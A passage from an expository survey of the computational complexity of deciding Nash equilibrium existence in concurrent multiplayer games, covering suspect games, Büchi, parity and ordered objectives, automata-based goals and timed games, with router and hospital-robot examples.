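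When objectives are given by Boolean circuits, Bouyer and colleagues build one circuit for Eve. For each set of suspects that can arise, it contains a copy of the circuit of every player in the set. There are polynomially many such sets, so the new circuit has polynomial size. Muller and Streett objectives also translate efficiently into circuits.

### How hard the problems are

The next table gives the results of Bouyer and colleagues. The last column applies to both the plain and the constrained existence problem.

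| Each player's objective | Eve's objective in the suspect game | Value problem | Existence of an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | safety | P-complete | NP-complete |
| Safety | several reachability objectives | P-complete | NP-complete |
| Büchi | co-Büchi | P-complete | P-complete |
| Co-Büchi | several Büchi objectives | P-complete | NP-complete |
| Parity | Streett | in UP ∩ co-UP | complete for polynomial time with parallel NP queries |
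| Rabin | Streett | NP-complete | complete for polynomial time with parallel NP queries |
| Streett | several Rabin objectives | coNP-complete | hard for polynomial time with parallel NP queries, in PSPACE |
| Muller | circuit | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Circuit | circuit | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and the P-complete problems are the hardest problems in P. A problem is in coNP if its "no" answers have short proofs. UP is the part of NP in which every "yes" answer has exactly one proof of the required form, and a problem in UP ∩ co-UP also has a unique proof for every "no" answer.

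For reachability, safety and co-Büchi objectives, the complexity rises from P for deciding whether one player can guarantee their goal (the value problem) to NP for deciding whether an equilibrium exists. When objectives are given by circuits, the value problem is already PSPACE-complete, and deciding whether an equilibrium exists is no harder because an algorithm can try every lasso in turn using polynomial memory.

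Streett objectives are the only ones in the table whose upper and lower bounds differ. Every parity objective is also a Streett objective, so the problem is at least as hard for Streett objectives as for parity objectives. The upper bound comes from the translation into circuits, which may discard structure that a better algorithm could use.

### Why Büchi objectives are easier

The common procedure only places the problem for Büchi objectives in NP. Bouyer and colleagues show that it is in P by replacing the guess with a systematic search through the graph.

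Every play eventually stays inside a strongly connected part of the graph, where each state is reachable from every other. A player with a Büchi objective wins if the play keeps visiting one of her targets there. If the play visits the whole of this part again and again, the winners are exactly the players with a target in it. The search works as follows:

1. If the bounds require a player to lose, delete her targets from the graph.
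2. Split the remaining graph into strongly connected components.
3. For each component K, let L be the players without a target in K, and solve Eve's co-Büchi game for L.
4. Delete from K the states where Eve does not win while everyone is a suspect, and the transitions that she cannot propose without losing.
5. If this changed K, return to step 2 with what remains of it. Otherwise, keep K.
6. Look for a component among those kept in which every player who has to win has a target, and which the play can reach from the starting state without leaving Eve's winning region for L.

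The search never deletes part of a solution. Suppose an equilibrium play ends up visiting exactly the states in K₀, and the search is working on a larger component K that contains K₀. Every player with a target in K₀ also has one in K, so every loser for K is also a loser for K₀. Eve therefore has no additional players to keep from winning, and she still wins wherever she won for K₀. The search thus keeps all the states and transitions that the equilibrium uses in K₀. The upper bounds do not affect this argument, because step 1 has already removed the targets of players who must lose.

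Each round of splitting produces separate, smaller graphs, and the search makes at most |States|² calls. Each call solves a co-Büchi game in polynomial time, so the whole search runs in polynomial time.

This argument fails for co-Büchi objectives because a player who wins in one component may lose in a larger one that contains it. With reachability objectives, whether a player wins also depends on the route to the component, and there may be exponentially many routes.

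The problem is P-hard for Büchi objectives because it can encode the evaluation of a circuit of AND and OR gates. One player chooses an input at every OR gate and another at every AND gate, until the play reaches an input with a fixed value and stays there. The OR player wants that value to be true, and she has a winning strategy exactly when the circuit outputs "true".

### The router as a repeated game

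In the repeated version of the router example, the states ok, pA and pB lead back to s0 instead of looping forever. A wants the play to visit pA infinitely often, B wants the same for pB, and C wants it for ok. As before, players see only states.

Without bounds, the algorithm starts with the whole graph, which is strongly connected. It contains a target for each of the three players, so L is empty and Eve wins automatically. Any play that keeps visiting ok, pA and pB is therefore the outcome of an equilibrium. In the original version, C could not win in any equilibrium, because the play ended after a single grant.

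Now suppose that A has to lose while B and C win. The algorithm deletes pA, and the states s0, x, ok and pB still form a strongly connected component. Eve only has to prevent A from winning, which she can do by always proposing a grant to B. The algorithm deletes nothing more and finds an equilibrium. In one such equilibrium, A always stays quiet, B alternates between asking and staying quiet, and C always grants the channel to B. A can affect when the network enters x, but she never gets the channel.

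If A and B both have to lose, L contains both devices and the algorithm deletes pA and pB. Then s0 and ok form a component, and x has no successor left. Whatever joint move Eve proposes in s0, Adam can take the play to x and keep A and B as suspects. He does this in every round and obeys whenever Eve proposes a grant. At least one device then receives the channel infinitely often and is still a suspect, so Eve loses. The algorithm deletes s0 and ok, and nothing remains.

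The following table covers every combination of losers, up to exchanging A and B.

| Who loses | Is there an equilibrium? | Example or reason |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | yes | the play keeps visiting ok, pA and pB |
| A | yes | B asks every other time, A never asks, and C always grants to B |
| C | yes | A always asks, B never does, and C alternates its grants |
| A and C | yes | B always asks, A never does, and C always grants to B |
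| A and B | no | C cannot tell which device deviated |
| all three | no | every round passes through ok, pA or pB |

If requests are visible, so that xA and xB are separate states, an equilibrium exists in which A and B both lose. Both devices stay quiet forever. If one deviates by requesting the channel, C grants it to the other from then on. The deviation is not profitable, even though the other device may then win.

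The repeated network also has equilibria that shut out only one device, whether or not requests are visible. An engineer who wants both devices to get the channel therefore cannot rely on the equilibrium in which all three players win.

### From 3SAT to reachability

Bouyer and colleagues prove that the constrained problem is NP-hard for reachability objectives by reducing 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, to it. The input to 3SAT is a list of clauses, each joining three literals (variables or their negations) with "or". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of truth values to the variables makes every clause true.

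The game has one player A, plus one player Cᵢ for each clause i. For each variable xₖ in order, A moves either to state xₖ, which sets the variable to true, or to state ¬xₖ, which sets it to false. The targets of Cᵢ are the states named after the literals in clause i. A is indifferent between all plays, and the clause players never have a choice.

For example, take the formula

(x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃).

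C₁ wants to visit x₁, x₂ or x₃, and C₂ wants to visit ¬x₁, ¬x₂ or x₃. A has eight possible routes. C₁ loses only on the route through ¬x₁, ¬x₂ and ¬x₃, and C₂ loses only on the route through x₁, x₂ and ¬x₃. Both win on the other six.

Every profile in this game is an equilibrium, since A does not care about the result and nobody else can act. So an equilibrium in which all the clause players win exists exactly when A has a route that makes every clause true, that is, when the formula is satisfiable. A formula with k variables gives 2ᵏ routes, but the number of states grows only in proportion to k.

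No player in this game has to guard against another. The problem is hard because the bounds require a single path that satisfies many players at once, which would be hard to find even in an ordinary graph. For n players, a program can go through all 2ⁿ sets of losers, compute Eve's winning region for each, and search that region for a path while recording whose targets the path has visited. Its running time is exponential in the number of players but polynomial in the number of states, so the problem is manageable when there are few players.

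The plain existence problem needs an extra step, because a turn-based game like this one always has an equilibrium. Bouyer and colleagues add the opening round of matching pennies described earlier once for each clause player, always against the same new player D. The extended game has an equilibrium exactly when the original game has one in which every clause player wins, and therefore exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

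For safety objectives, the clause players want to avoid their former target states. The formula is then satisfiable exactly when there is an equilibrium in which all of them lose. Opening rounds cannot enforce this requirement, so the proof adds final rounds of matching pennies between A and each clause player. A wants to avoid a final state u, and the clause players want to avoid a final state t. A can always steer the play to t by matching her opponents' coins, so every equilibrium ends there. But any clause player could send the play to u instead, and would do so unless she had already lost.

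### Counting queries for parity and Rabin objectives

Step 3 of the common procedure becomes harder with parity or Rabin objectives, because it requires solving a Streett game, which is coNP-complete. If Adam wins the suspect game from some configuration, he has a winning strategy that depends only on the current configuration. This strategy is a short proof that he wins, since a computer can check it quickly. An equilibrium requires Eve to win after every possible deviation, but she may need to remember much more about the play, so there may be no short proof that she wins.

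Bouyer and colleagues get around this with two ideas. The first keeps the number of Streett games small. There may be 2ⁿ sets of losers, but after a deviation only the losers among the remaining suspects matter, so the size of the transition table limits the algorithm to polynomially many cases, as with safety objectives. Each case consists of a configuration reached by a deviation and a set of losers among its suspects.

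The other idea is to count the cases that Adam wins. Suppose there are 100 cases. For each k from 1 to 100, the algorithm uses an NP solver to check whether Adam wins at least k of them. A "yes" has a short proof, which lists k cases and a winning strategy for Adam in each. If the answers are "yes" up to 37 and "no" from 38 on, Adam wins exactly 37 cases.

If Adam is known to win exactly 37 of the 100 cases, a list of 37 different cases with a winning strategy for him in each proves that Eve wins the other 63. An NP solver can therefore look for such a list together with a lasso that meets the bounds and from which no deviation leads to a case on the list. If it finds both, the lasso is an equilibrium outcome.

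The algorithm can make the last query without waiting for the earlier answers by asking it for every possible number of wins, including zero. It then uses only the answer for 37. A "yes" for a smaller number could be wrong, because the list might omit some of Adam's wins. The algorithm can therefore send all its queries in one batch, so the problem is solvable in polynomial time with parallel NP queries.

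When players see each other's actions, a deviation leaves only one suspect. With parity objectives, Eve then plays an ordinary parity game against that player, and her wins also have short proofs. The problem is in NP in this case because the algorithm can guess these proofs along with the lasso and no longer has to count.

### Why parity objectives really need the extra power

Bouyer and colleagues also prove that the problem for parity objectives is hard for the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with parallel NP queries. A typical problem in this class is to decide whether an even number of the formulas on a given list are satisfiable. A game that encodes this problem has to penalise both false claims that a formula is satisfiable and false claims that it is unsatisfiable.

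In one construction, a player called the claimant goes through the list of formulas in repeated rounds, claiming that each formula is satisfiable or unsatisfiable. The states record whether she has made an even or odd number of "satisfiable" claims in the current round. She wins if infinitely many rounds end with an even number.

After claiming that a formula is satisfiable, the claimant must choose a literal from each clause. A method that Ummels used for co-Büchi objectives tests these choices. For each variable xₖ, a player Bₖ wants the play to visit xₖ only finitely often. Whenever the claimant chooses ¬xₖ, Bₖ can take the play to a final state where Bₖ wins and the claimant loses. If the formula is satisfiable, the claimant can always choose literals that are true under one assignment, and then any Bₖ who loses never has a chance to leave. If the formula is unsatisfiable and the claimant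 keeps making the claim, she chooses both xₖ and ¬xₖ infinitely often for some variable xₖ. The corresponding Bₖ loses but could win by leaving, so the profile is not an equilibrium.

A claim that a formula is unsatisfiable requires a different test, since no single assignment can confirm it. Either of two players, D and E, can start a challenge to the claim alone, and the states do not show which of them did. In the challenge, the claimant names one clause after another forever. D and E together choose one of the three literals in each clause, and either can change the choice to any of the three by changing only her own action. Both therefore remain suspects, and Eve has to make both lose.

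Their parity objectives use these numbers:

| State | Number for D | Number for E |
|---|---|---|
| xₖ | 2k | 2k − 1 |
| ¬xₖ | 2k − 1 | 2k |

A player wins if the smallest number that recurs infinitely often is even. All other states have a larger odd number for both players, so both lose if there is no challenge.

If the formula is satisfiable, Adam can fix a satisfying assignment and always choose literals that it makes true. Let xₖ be the variable with the smallest index among those whose literals recur. Only one of xₖ and ¬xₖ recurs. If xₖ recurs, D wins, and if ¬xₖ recurs, E wins. Either way, a suspect gains from the challenge, so the claimant cannot make this claim in an equilibrium.

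Suppose the formula is unsatisfiable. If Adam can win the challenge, he can win it with a strategy that always chooses the same literal for a given clause. Under any such strategy, the chosen literals cannot all be true under one assignment, so for some k he chooses xₖ in one clause and ¬xₖ in another. Eve can have the claimant alternate between these two clauses. The smallest recurring number is then 2k − 1 for both D and E, and both lose. Adam therefore has no winning strategy, and Eve wins the challenge.

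In an equilibrium, every claim of "unsatisfiable" is true and false claims of "satisfiable" occur only finitely often, so all claims are correct from some round onwards. The claimant can therefore win exactly when the number of satisfiable formulas is even. The construction relies on D and E being suspects at the same time. If their actions were visible, Eve would only have to defeat one of them, and she could do so even if the formula were satisfiable.

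### Results from 2025 and 2026

Algorithms for two-player parity games have improved recently, but even a polynomial-time algorithm would change only the value column of the table. The equilibrium problem for parity objectives would remain complete for polynomial time with parallel NP queries, because its hardness comes from satisfiability and from pairs of suspects.

Whether parity games can be solved in polynomial time has been a prominent question since the early 1990s. Quasipolynomial-time algorithms have been known since 2017, meaning that the exponent grows only like a power of the logarithm of the input size. *Attractors Is All You Need* (2025) presents an algorithm with running time proportional to n²(n + m) for n states and m transitions, which would settle the question. Nearly a year later, however, *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (2026) still cites quasipolynomial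 time as the known bound.

AI systems have contributed to the closely related theory of mean-payoff games. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results found by an internal OpenAI model, includes quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games with a Fixed Number of Random Positions* (2026) aims for a stronger, polynomial bound when the number of random positions is fixed. Parity games reduce to mean-payoff games with no random positions, so a polynomial algorithm for this case would put parity games in P.

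The problems listed as NP-complete have no polynomial-time algorithm unless P equals NP. Whether P equals NP is still open, and *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a 3 December 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

The evidence for exact running times has changed. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3SAT with n variables requires time exponential in n. Because the reduction to reachability games uses a number of states proportional to the number of variables, the hypothesis implied that any algorithm for the constrained problem would need time exponential in the number of states. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model found the result, which also has a formal version in the proof checker Lean.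 The constrained problem is still NP-complete, but this argument that it requires exponential time no longer holds.

This does not automatically provide a faster way to find equilibria, because the reduction turns formulas into games and a faster algorithm would need a translation in the opposite direction. If that translation produces a formula with many more variables than the game has states, the improvement may disappear.

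A practical benefit also seems unlikely soon. OpenAI announced its own subexponential algorithm for satisfiability on 26 October 2026. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

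## Deciding existence when each player ranks several goals

Suppose a hospital robot wants to keep delivering medicine, meals and laundry. Whether it gains by deviating depends on which of these goals the proposed play already meets. Bouyer and colleagues therefore fix each player's result in advance, which reduces each ranking to a single goal again.

### Fixing the payoffs

With ordered Büchi objectives, each play gives a player a vector with one bit per goal. The general algorithm for the constrained existence problem works as follows:

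1. Choose a payoff vector for each player that respects the bounds.
2. For each player, build a circuit that outputs "true" if a play improves on her vector.
3. Treat this circuit as her only goal, and look for an equilibrium in which nobody meets the new goal and the outcome gives exactly the chosen vectors.
4. If there is none, try the next combination of vectors.

The algorithm builds the circuit in step 2 from the one that defines the preorder. That circuit takes two vectors v and w and outputs "true" if w is at least as good as v. The algorithm sets w to the chosen vector, replaces each bit of v with an "or" over the target states of the corresponding goal, and negates the output. The new circuit outputs "true" for every play that is better than the chosen vector or incomparable to it, as the strict definition of equilibrium requires.

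Step 3 must also check the outcome's vectors against the chosen ones. A play that gives a player less than her chosen vector also fails her new goal, so without this check, the procedure would miss deviations that only bring her up to the chosen vector.

If the robot currently delivers only meals, its vector is (0,1,0), and the circuit expresses one of these conditions:

| Preorder | A play improves on (0,1,0) if the robot keeps delivering |
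|---|---|
| Disjunction | (no play does) |
| Maximise | laundry |
| Subset | medicine or laundry |
| Conjunction | medicine, meals and laundry |
| Counting | at least two of the three |
| Lexicographic | medicine, or both meals and laundry |

With single circuit goals, deciding existence takes only polynomial space. The algorithm can reuse this space for each of the possibly exponentially many combinations of vectors, so the problem with several ranked goals also takes only polynomial space. It is PSPACE-hard as well, since it includes games in which each player has a single circuit goal. Such a goal can be expressed as a preorder by giving the player one Büchi objective per state and comparing the circuit's outputs for the two vectors.

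### When an improvement is a single Büchi goal

For some preorders, the condition in step 2 is much simpler than a general circuit. Bouyer and colleagues call an ordered Büchi objective reducible if, for every vector, being at least as good as that vector is equivalent to visiting one set of states infinitely often. They call it co-reducible if the same is true of being an improvement on the vector. In both cases, the set must be computable in polynomial time.

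Let T₁, T₂ and T₃ be the states in which the robot delivers medicine, meals and laundry. The table gives the set that the robot has to keep visiting.

| Vector | Maximise: at least as good | Maximise: improvement | Subset: at least as good | Subset: improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | all states | T₁ ∪ T₂ ∪ T₃ | all states | T₁ ∪ T₂ ∪ T₃ |
| (0,1,0) | T₂ ∪ T₃ | T₃ | T₂ | T₁ ∪ T₃ |
| (1,1,0) | T₂ ∪ T₃ | T₃ | both T₁ and T₂ | T₃ |
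| (1,1,1) | T₃ | none | each of T₁, T₂ and T₃ | none |

For maximise, each condition is always to keep visiting a single set. For "at least as good", the set contains the targets from the last goal met onwards, and for an improvement it contains only the later targets. Under the subset preorder, an improvement means meeting some goal that the vector misses, so the set is the union of the missed targets. But to do at least as well as (1,1,0), the robot must keep visiting both T₁ and T₂, and visits to their union are not enough. The subset preorder is therefore co-reducible but not reducible. The two properties can differ only when some vectors are incomparable, because if a preorder ranks every pair, improving on one level means doing at least as well as the next level up.

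Disjunction has both properties. Conjunction, counting and lexicographic orders have neither, because their conditions can require several goals at once. Suppose a lexicographic robot has the vector (0,1,0). Let state a belong only to T₂ and state b only to T₃. Alternating between a and b gives (0,1,1), which is an improvement, so a suitable target set would have to contain a or b. But staying in a gives (0,1,0) again, and staying in b gives (0,0,1), which is worse, so neither state can belong to the set.

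Because of co-reducibility, the component search for single Büchi goals also works here, with two changes. First, the search enforces an upper bound by deleting the states that would improve on it. Second, it computes the vector each player gets when the play visits every state of a component infinitely often, and Eve must then keep the remaining suspects from visiting their improvement sets infinitely often, which is still a co-Büchi game. A larger component meets at least as many goals, so with a monotonic preorder it gives Eve no more improvements to prevent, and the search never discards part of a solution. Both existence problems are therefore in P for disjunction, maximise and subset, even if different players use different preorders among these three.

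The repeated router example shows the effect of a second goal. Suppose each device most wants to keep receiving the channel, but otherwise wants the network to keep returning to ok. B's preference is then the maximise preorder with the targets ok and pB, in that order.

To find an equilibrium in which B does no better than its second choice, the search deletes pB and keeps the component with s0, x, ok and pA, because C can always grant the channel to A. To find one in which B gets neither goal, the search also deletes ok, leaving s0, x and pA. Whatever Eve proposes in s0, Adam can move to ok with B among the suspects, so no such equilibrium exists. When B wanted only the channel, A could monopolise it in equilibrium without the network ever returning to ok, but with the second goal B gains by copying A's choice, which sends the network to ok.

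### Results for ordered Büchi goals

Bouyer and colleagues obtain these results:

| Preorder | Value problem | Existence | Constrained existence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjunction, maximise | P-complete | P-complete | P-complete |
| Subset | P-complete | P-complete | P-complete |
| Conjunction, lexicographic | P-complete | P-hard, in NP | NP-complete |
| Counting | coNP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
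| Monotonic circuit | coNP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Any circuit | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

Deciding existence stays in NP for monotonic preorders because Eve needs no memory in the suspect game. Any strategy for Eve can be replaced by one that depends only on the current configuration and never makes the play visit additional states infinitely often. With a monotonic preorder, visiting fewer states infinitely often cannot turn a harmless deviation into a profitable one. An algorithm can therefore guess such a strategy along with the lasso, keep only the moves that the strategy allows, and check the strongly connected components of the resulting graph. The argument fails for a robot that wants to keep using exactly one lift, since giving up a second lift would be an improvement.

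Existence is harder to decide under counting than under maximise because the opponents can choose which goals to concede. They can hold a maximising player to a given level just by avoiding one set of states. But if they want to hold a counting player to three goals out of six, they may have to choose among twenty combinations of goals, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of goals.

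The hardness proof turns this choice into satisfiability. Take the formula

(x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬x₃).

In each round, player B chooses a value for every variable and then picks one literal from each clause. Player A has one Büchi goal for each of the six literals, which she meets if B chooses that literal infinitely often in either part of the round. She meets at least three goals, because every variable gets a value in every round. B can hold her to exactly three if he always uses the same satisfying assignment and picks only literals that are true under it. Here he can do this by making x₂ true and picking it from both clauses. If a formula with n variables is unsatisfiable, A can guarantee n + 1 goals.

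Adding an opening round of matching pennies to the game extends the proof to plain existence. B wins at exit, and exit counts towards n of A's goals. The extended game has an equilibrium exactly when A cannot guarantee n + 1 goals, that is, when the formula is satisfiable.

Counting winning players is easier than counting one player's goals. Bhaduri shows that when each player has a single Büchi goal, deciding whether some equilibrium has at least a given number of winners is in P. A larger component never has fewer winners, so counting the winners in the reachable components that the search keeps is enough.

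### The gap for conjunction and lexicographic orders

A player can guarantee a conjunction of Büchi goals by pursuing them one after another and then starting again. For a lexicographic threshold, she waits in turn for each goal that the threshold vector marks as met, and starts again early if she visits the target of a more important goal that the vector marks as unmet. In both cases, a small automaton can track her progress, so the value problem is in P. Combining one automaton for each player makes the game exponentially larger, so the automata do not give a polynomial algorithm for equilibria.

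The constrained problem is NP-hard because upper bounds can force a play to be consistent. In the proof, player A controls every move and repeatedly chooses a value for each variable of a formula. For each clause, she has a Büchi goal to see at least one of its literals infinitely often. For each variable xᵢ, a player Bᵢ has two goals, to see xᵢ infinitely often and to see ¬xᵢ infinitely often. The bounds require A to meet all her goals and each Bᵢ to miss at least one. A must therefore eventually settle on one value for each variable, and these values must satisfy every clause, which is possible exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

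This proof does not show whether plain existence is also hard, because an opening round of matching pennies can enforce only lower bounds on payoffs. The final rounds that enforce losses for safety goals do not work here either, because they require a player to have already lost for good, which cannot happen with Büchi goals. Reducing from the value problem would not give a better complexity lower bound, because that problem is in P.

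No later proof has turned up that plain existence is in P or that it is NP-hard. Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin note in *Games with ω-Automatic Preference Relations* that their automata can express all the preference relations in the 2015 article. But they study turn-based games, where an equilibrium always exists for conjunction and lexicographic orders, so the uncertainty concerns only games with simultaneous moves. The PSPACE-completeness result of Bruyère and colleagues does not resolve it, because their games are also turn-based and their hardness proof uses more general preferences.

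### Why reachability goals can be harder

For ordered reachability objectives, the plain and constrained existence problems have the same complexity:

| Preorder | Value problem | Existence, with or without constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Disjunction, maximise | P-complete | NP-complete |
| Subset | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |
| Conjunction, counting, lexicographic | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
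| Circuit, monotonic or not | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

Bouyer and colleagues analyse these games by adding the set of states visited so far to each state, which turns reachability goals into Büchi goals. The resulting game is exponentially larger, but an algorithm can explore the suspect game one branch at a time without constructing all of it. Along a branch, the set of visited states can only grow and the set of suspects can only shrink. Some configuration therefore repeats after polynomially many steps, and the algorithm can then check whether any remaining suspect has improved. This gives the PSPACE upper bound.

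The lower bound comes from quantified formulas, whose truth is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. For example:

∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ ∃x₄ (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₄) ∧ ¬x₄

The players set each variable once, in order. Player B chooses the values of x₁ and x₃, which have "for all" quantifiers, and player A chooses the values of x₂ and x₄. A has one reachability goal per clause, with the clause's literals as targets. She can guarantee all three goals exactly when the formula is true.

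In this example, B can stop A by making x₁ false. A then has to make x₄ false to satisfy the third clause, so she needs x₂ to be true to satisfy the second. But B can now make x₃ true, and the first clause fails.

If the game repeated forever and A had Büchi goals instead, she could meet all three. She could make x₂ false in every round, which satisfies the first clause, and alternate the value of x₄ to meet the other two goals in different rounds. With reachability goals and a single pass, she has no later round in which to meet any goal she missed.

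Bouyer and colleagues again add a round of matching pennies to extend the hardness result to plain existence. A has to rank exit just below meeting all her goals. For conjunction, counting and lexicographic orders, the vector (1, …, 1, 0) has this rank, since no result that misses a goal is better. The extended game then has an equilibrium exactly when the formula is false.

The subset preorder has no such level, because vectors such as (1,1,0) and (1,0,1) are incomparable. Under this preorder, deciding whether an equilibrium exists is easier than the value problem, unless NP equals PSPACE. The value problem may require a player to guarantee reaching several targets, but a deviation is profitable if it reaches just one target that the proposed play misses. After guessing the lasso, an algorithm can therefore merge each player's missed targets into one and solve the resulting game, where each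 player has a single reachability goal.

### Choosing a preorder

When the players' goals are clear but their trade-offs are not, the subset preorder is a good starting point. Its equilibria remain equilibria under every monotonic ranking, and with Büchi goals the search takes polynomial time. If the search finds none, the players' actual rankings may still allow equilibria that the subset preorder rules out.

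Maximise suits a player who cares only about the most important goal she meets. Under this order, a robot that ranks medicine above meals would be indifferent to whether it delivered meals, as long as it kept delivering medicine. If it would rather deliver both, the lexicographic order describes it better.

An engineer can still check a lexicographic system using the preorders that need less computation. Every equilibrium under the subset preorder is also a lexicographic equilibrium, and every lexicographic equilibrium is an equilibrium under maximise with the list reversed. To ask about a particular recurring behaviour, the engineer can add an observer who has no choices and whose single Büchi goal is that behaviour. The lexicographic system has an equilibrium in which the observer wins if the subset search finds one, and has none if the maximise search finds none. The engineer needs the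 NP algorithm only when neither search settles the question. If players use the counting preorder instead, disjunction can replace maximise in the second search, but it rules out fewer candidates because a player who meets one goal never gains by meeting more.

If every play eventually stays in one state forever, the engineer can group the states as in the power-control game and use the maximise order instead of the counting, conjunction or lexicographic order.

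For reachability goals, the engineer can record in each state which targets the play has visited and then use the Büchi algorithms. Tracking three one-off deliveries multiplies the number of states by at most eight, but tracking thirty multiplies it by up to about a billion. If a recurring goal describes a component's task as well as reaching each target once does, using the recurring goal avoids this growth.

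## Extending the method to automata, timed systems and partial signals

Recording visited targets in the states produces a larger game, and an engineer who analyses it needs to know that its equilibria match those of the original. The same is true when the engineer replaces an infinite-state model with a finite one. Bouyer and colleagues establish this match with a relation between games that they call game simulation.

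### Game simulation

Let G and G′ be two games with the same players. A relation between their states is a game simulation if, whenever it relates a state s of G to a state s′ of G′, every joint move m in s has a counterpart m′ in s′ that meets two conditions:

1. The moves m and m′ lead to related states.
2. For every state t′ of G′, there is a related state t of G such that Susp((s′, t′), m′) ⊆ Susp((s, t), m).

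An ordinary simulation only matches the steps of one system with steps of the other, as in condition 1. Condition 2 adds that when a deviation takes the play in G′ to t′, every player then under suspicion must also be a suspect after the matching step in G.

The simulation is preference-preserving if every player ranks related plays the same way in both games. Every equilibrium of G then has a counterpart in G′ with a related outcome. In this counterpart, the players use the moves of G′ that correspond to those prescribed by the original equilibrium. Suppose player A could gain by deviating from them. She would be a suspect at every step of the resulting play. By condition 2, G has a related play along which she is also a suspect throughout, so she could have produced that play by deviating from the original equilibrium. She would have gained there too, which contradicts its being an equilibrium.

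The router example shows why condition 2 is necessary. We relate the state x of the original network to both xA and xB in the version with visible requests. If the plan is (0, 0) and the play moves to xA, only A is a suspect. The matching step to x in the original network makes both A and B suspects, so condition 2 holds. The four original equilibria therefore carry over to that version.

In the opposite direction, condition 2 fails because a step to x has the suspects A and B, but xA accounts only for A and xB only for B. The two equilibria in which C wins depend on this distinction and have no counterpart in the original network. An ordinary simulation exists in both directions, so it would not reveal the difference.

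### Goals given by automata

A deterministic automaton can check whether the hospital robot disinfects itself after leaving an isolation ward. Its three states represent the robot being clean, needing disinfection, and having broken the rule. The product of the game and the automaton has a state (s, q) for every game state s and automaton state q. When a joint move takes the game from s to s′, the automaton reads s and moves from q to its next state. The robot's goal then depends only on which automaton states are visited infinitely often, so it becomes an ordinary Büchi or Rabin goal.

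The game and the product simulate each other. Because the automaton is deterministic, each play of the game corresponds to exactly one play of the product, and matching steps have the same suspects. With a nondeterministic automaton, someone would have to choose the run, and that choice would be a move in the game.

The engineer repeats the construction for every player, which multiplies the size of the game by the size of each automaton. With twenty robots and three-state automata, each state of the game can become as many as 3²⁰ states, or about 3.5 billion. Bouyer and colleagues then apply a deterministic version of their algorithm for Rabin goals. Its running time is exponential in the number of players and Rabin pairs, but polynomial in the size of the graph when those numbers are fixed. The total time is therefore singly exponential even though the product is exponentially large, so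 both existence problems are in EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time.

The lower-bound proof starts from a standard PSPACE-complete problem, which asks whether several finite automata all accept a common word. One player spells out a word letter by letter and is indifferent to the result. Every other player wins if her automaton accepts the word. Nobody can gain by deviating, so an equilibrium in which everyone wins exists exactly when the automata accept a common word. Adding opening rounds of matching pennies extends the proof to the question of whether any equilibrium exists.

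The shortest non-empty word that several automata all accept can be much longer than their total number of states. Three automata that check whether a word's length is divisible by 2, 3 and 5 respectively need only ten states in total, but the shortest non-empty word they all accept has thirty letters. Adding an automaton for a new prime p adds p states but multiplies this length by p. An equilibrium lasso may therefore be too long to serve as a short proof.

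### The gap between PSPACE and EXPTIME

The abstract of the 2011 conference paper by Bouyer and colleagues calls the problem EXPTIME-complete for deterministic Büchi automata and PSPACE-complete for 1-weak automata, whose only cycles are self-loops. The 2015 article keeps the EXPTIME upper bound for Büchi automata but proves only PSPACE-hardness, so the PSPACE lower bound is more reliable.

The limit on the number of suspects also makes EXPTIME-hardness look unlikely. After a deviation, the number of suspects is at most the logarithm of the transition table's size, and Eve only needs to track these players' automata. Their product has quasipolynomial size, far smaller than the product for all players. An algorithm can guess the main play one step at a time, remembering only the current state of each automaton, and solve one of the smaller games for each possible deviation. This needs at most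 quasipolynomial memory. If the problem were EXPTIME-hard, every problem solvable in exponential time could be solved in quasipolynomial memory, which would be surprising.

When a deviation always leaves a single suspect, the smaller games have polynomial size and the same method needs only polynomial memory. This is consistent with the PSPACE-completeness result of Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2026) for turn-based games. *Nash Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Multiagent Concurrent Games* (Rajasekaran and Vardi, 2021) also proves PSPACE-completeness for concurrent games with goals given by deterministic automata on finite words, by combining safety games with a search for lassos in Büchi automata. Neither result covers concurrent games with goals given by Büchi automata, for which the upper and lower bounds from 2015 still do not match.

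### Timed games

In a timed game, the player who proposes the shortest delay moves next. The state includes clocks that all run at the same speed, and transitions can reset a clock or require its value to lie within whole-number limits.

For example, robot A may plan to call a lift after three seconds, while robot B plans to call it after two. B then moves first, but A could have moved first by proposing a one-second delay, which is why the game has to be concurrent. The model also needs a rule for ties, because the definition of a suspect assumes that each joint move has a single result.

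Clocks have real values, so a timed game has infinitely many states. The suspect game is still correct, but an algorithm needs a finite model. The usual solution is to group clock values into regions. Two sets of clock values are in the same region if they agree on each clock's whole part, on which clocks show whole numbers, and on the order of the fractional parts. Once a clock passes the largest limit in the model, its exact value no longer matters.

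Suppose clock x shows 0.3 and clock y shows 1.6. The values 0.1 and 1.9 belong to the same region, because in both cases y reaches a whole number before x does. The values 0.8 and 1.2 belong to a different region, because x reaches a whole number first. From two points in the same region, the clocks pass through the same regions in the same order, so the same actions become available.

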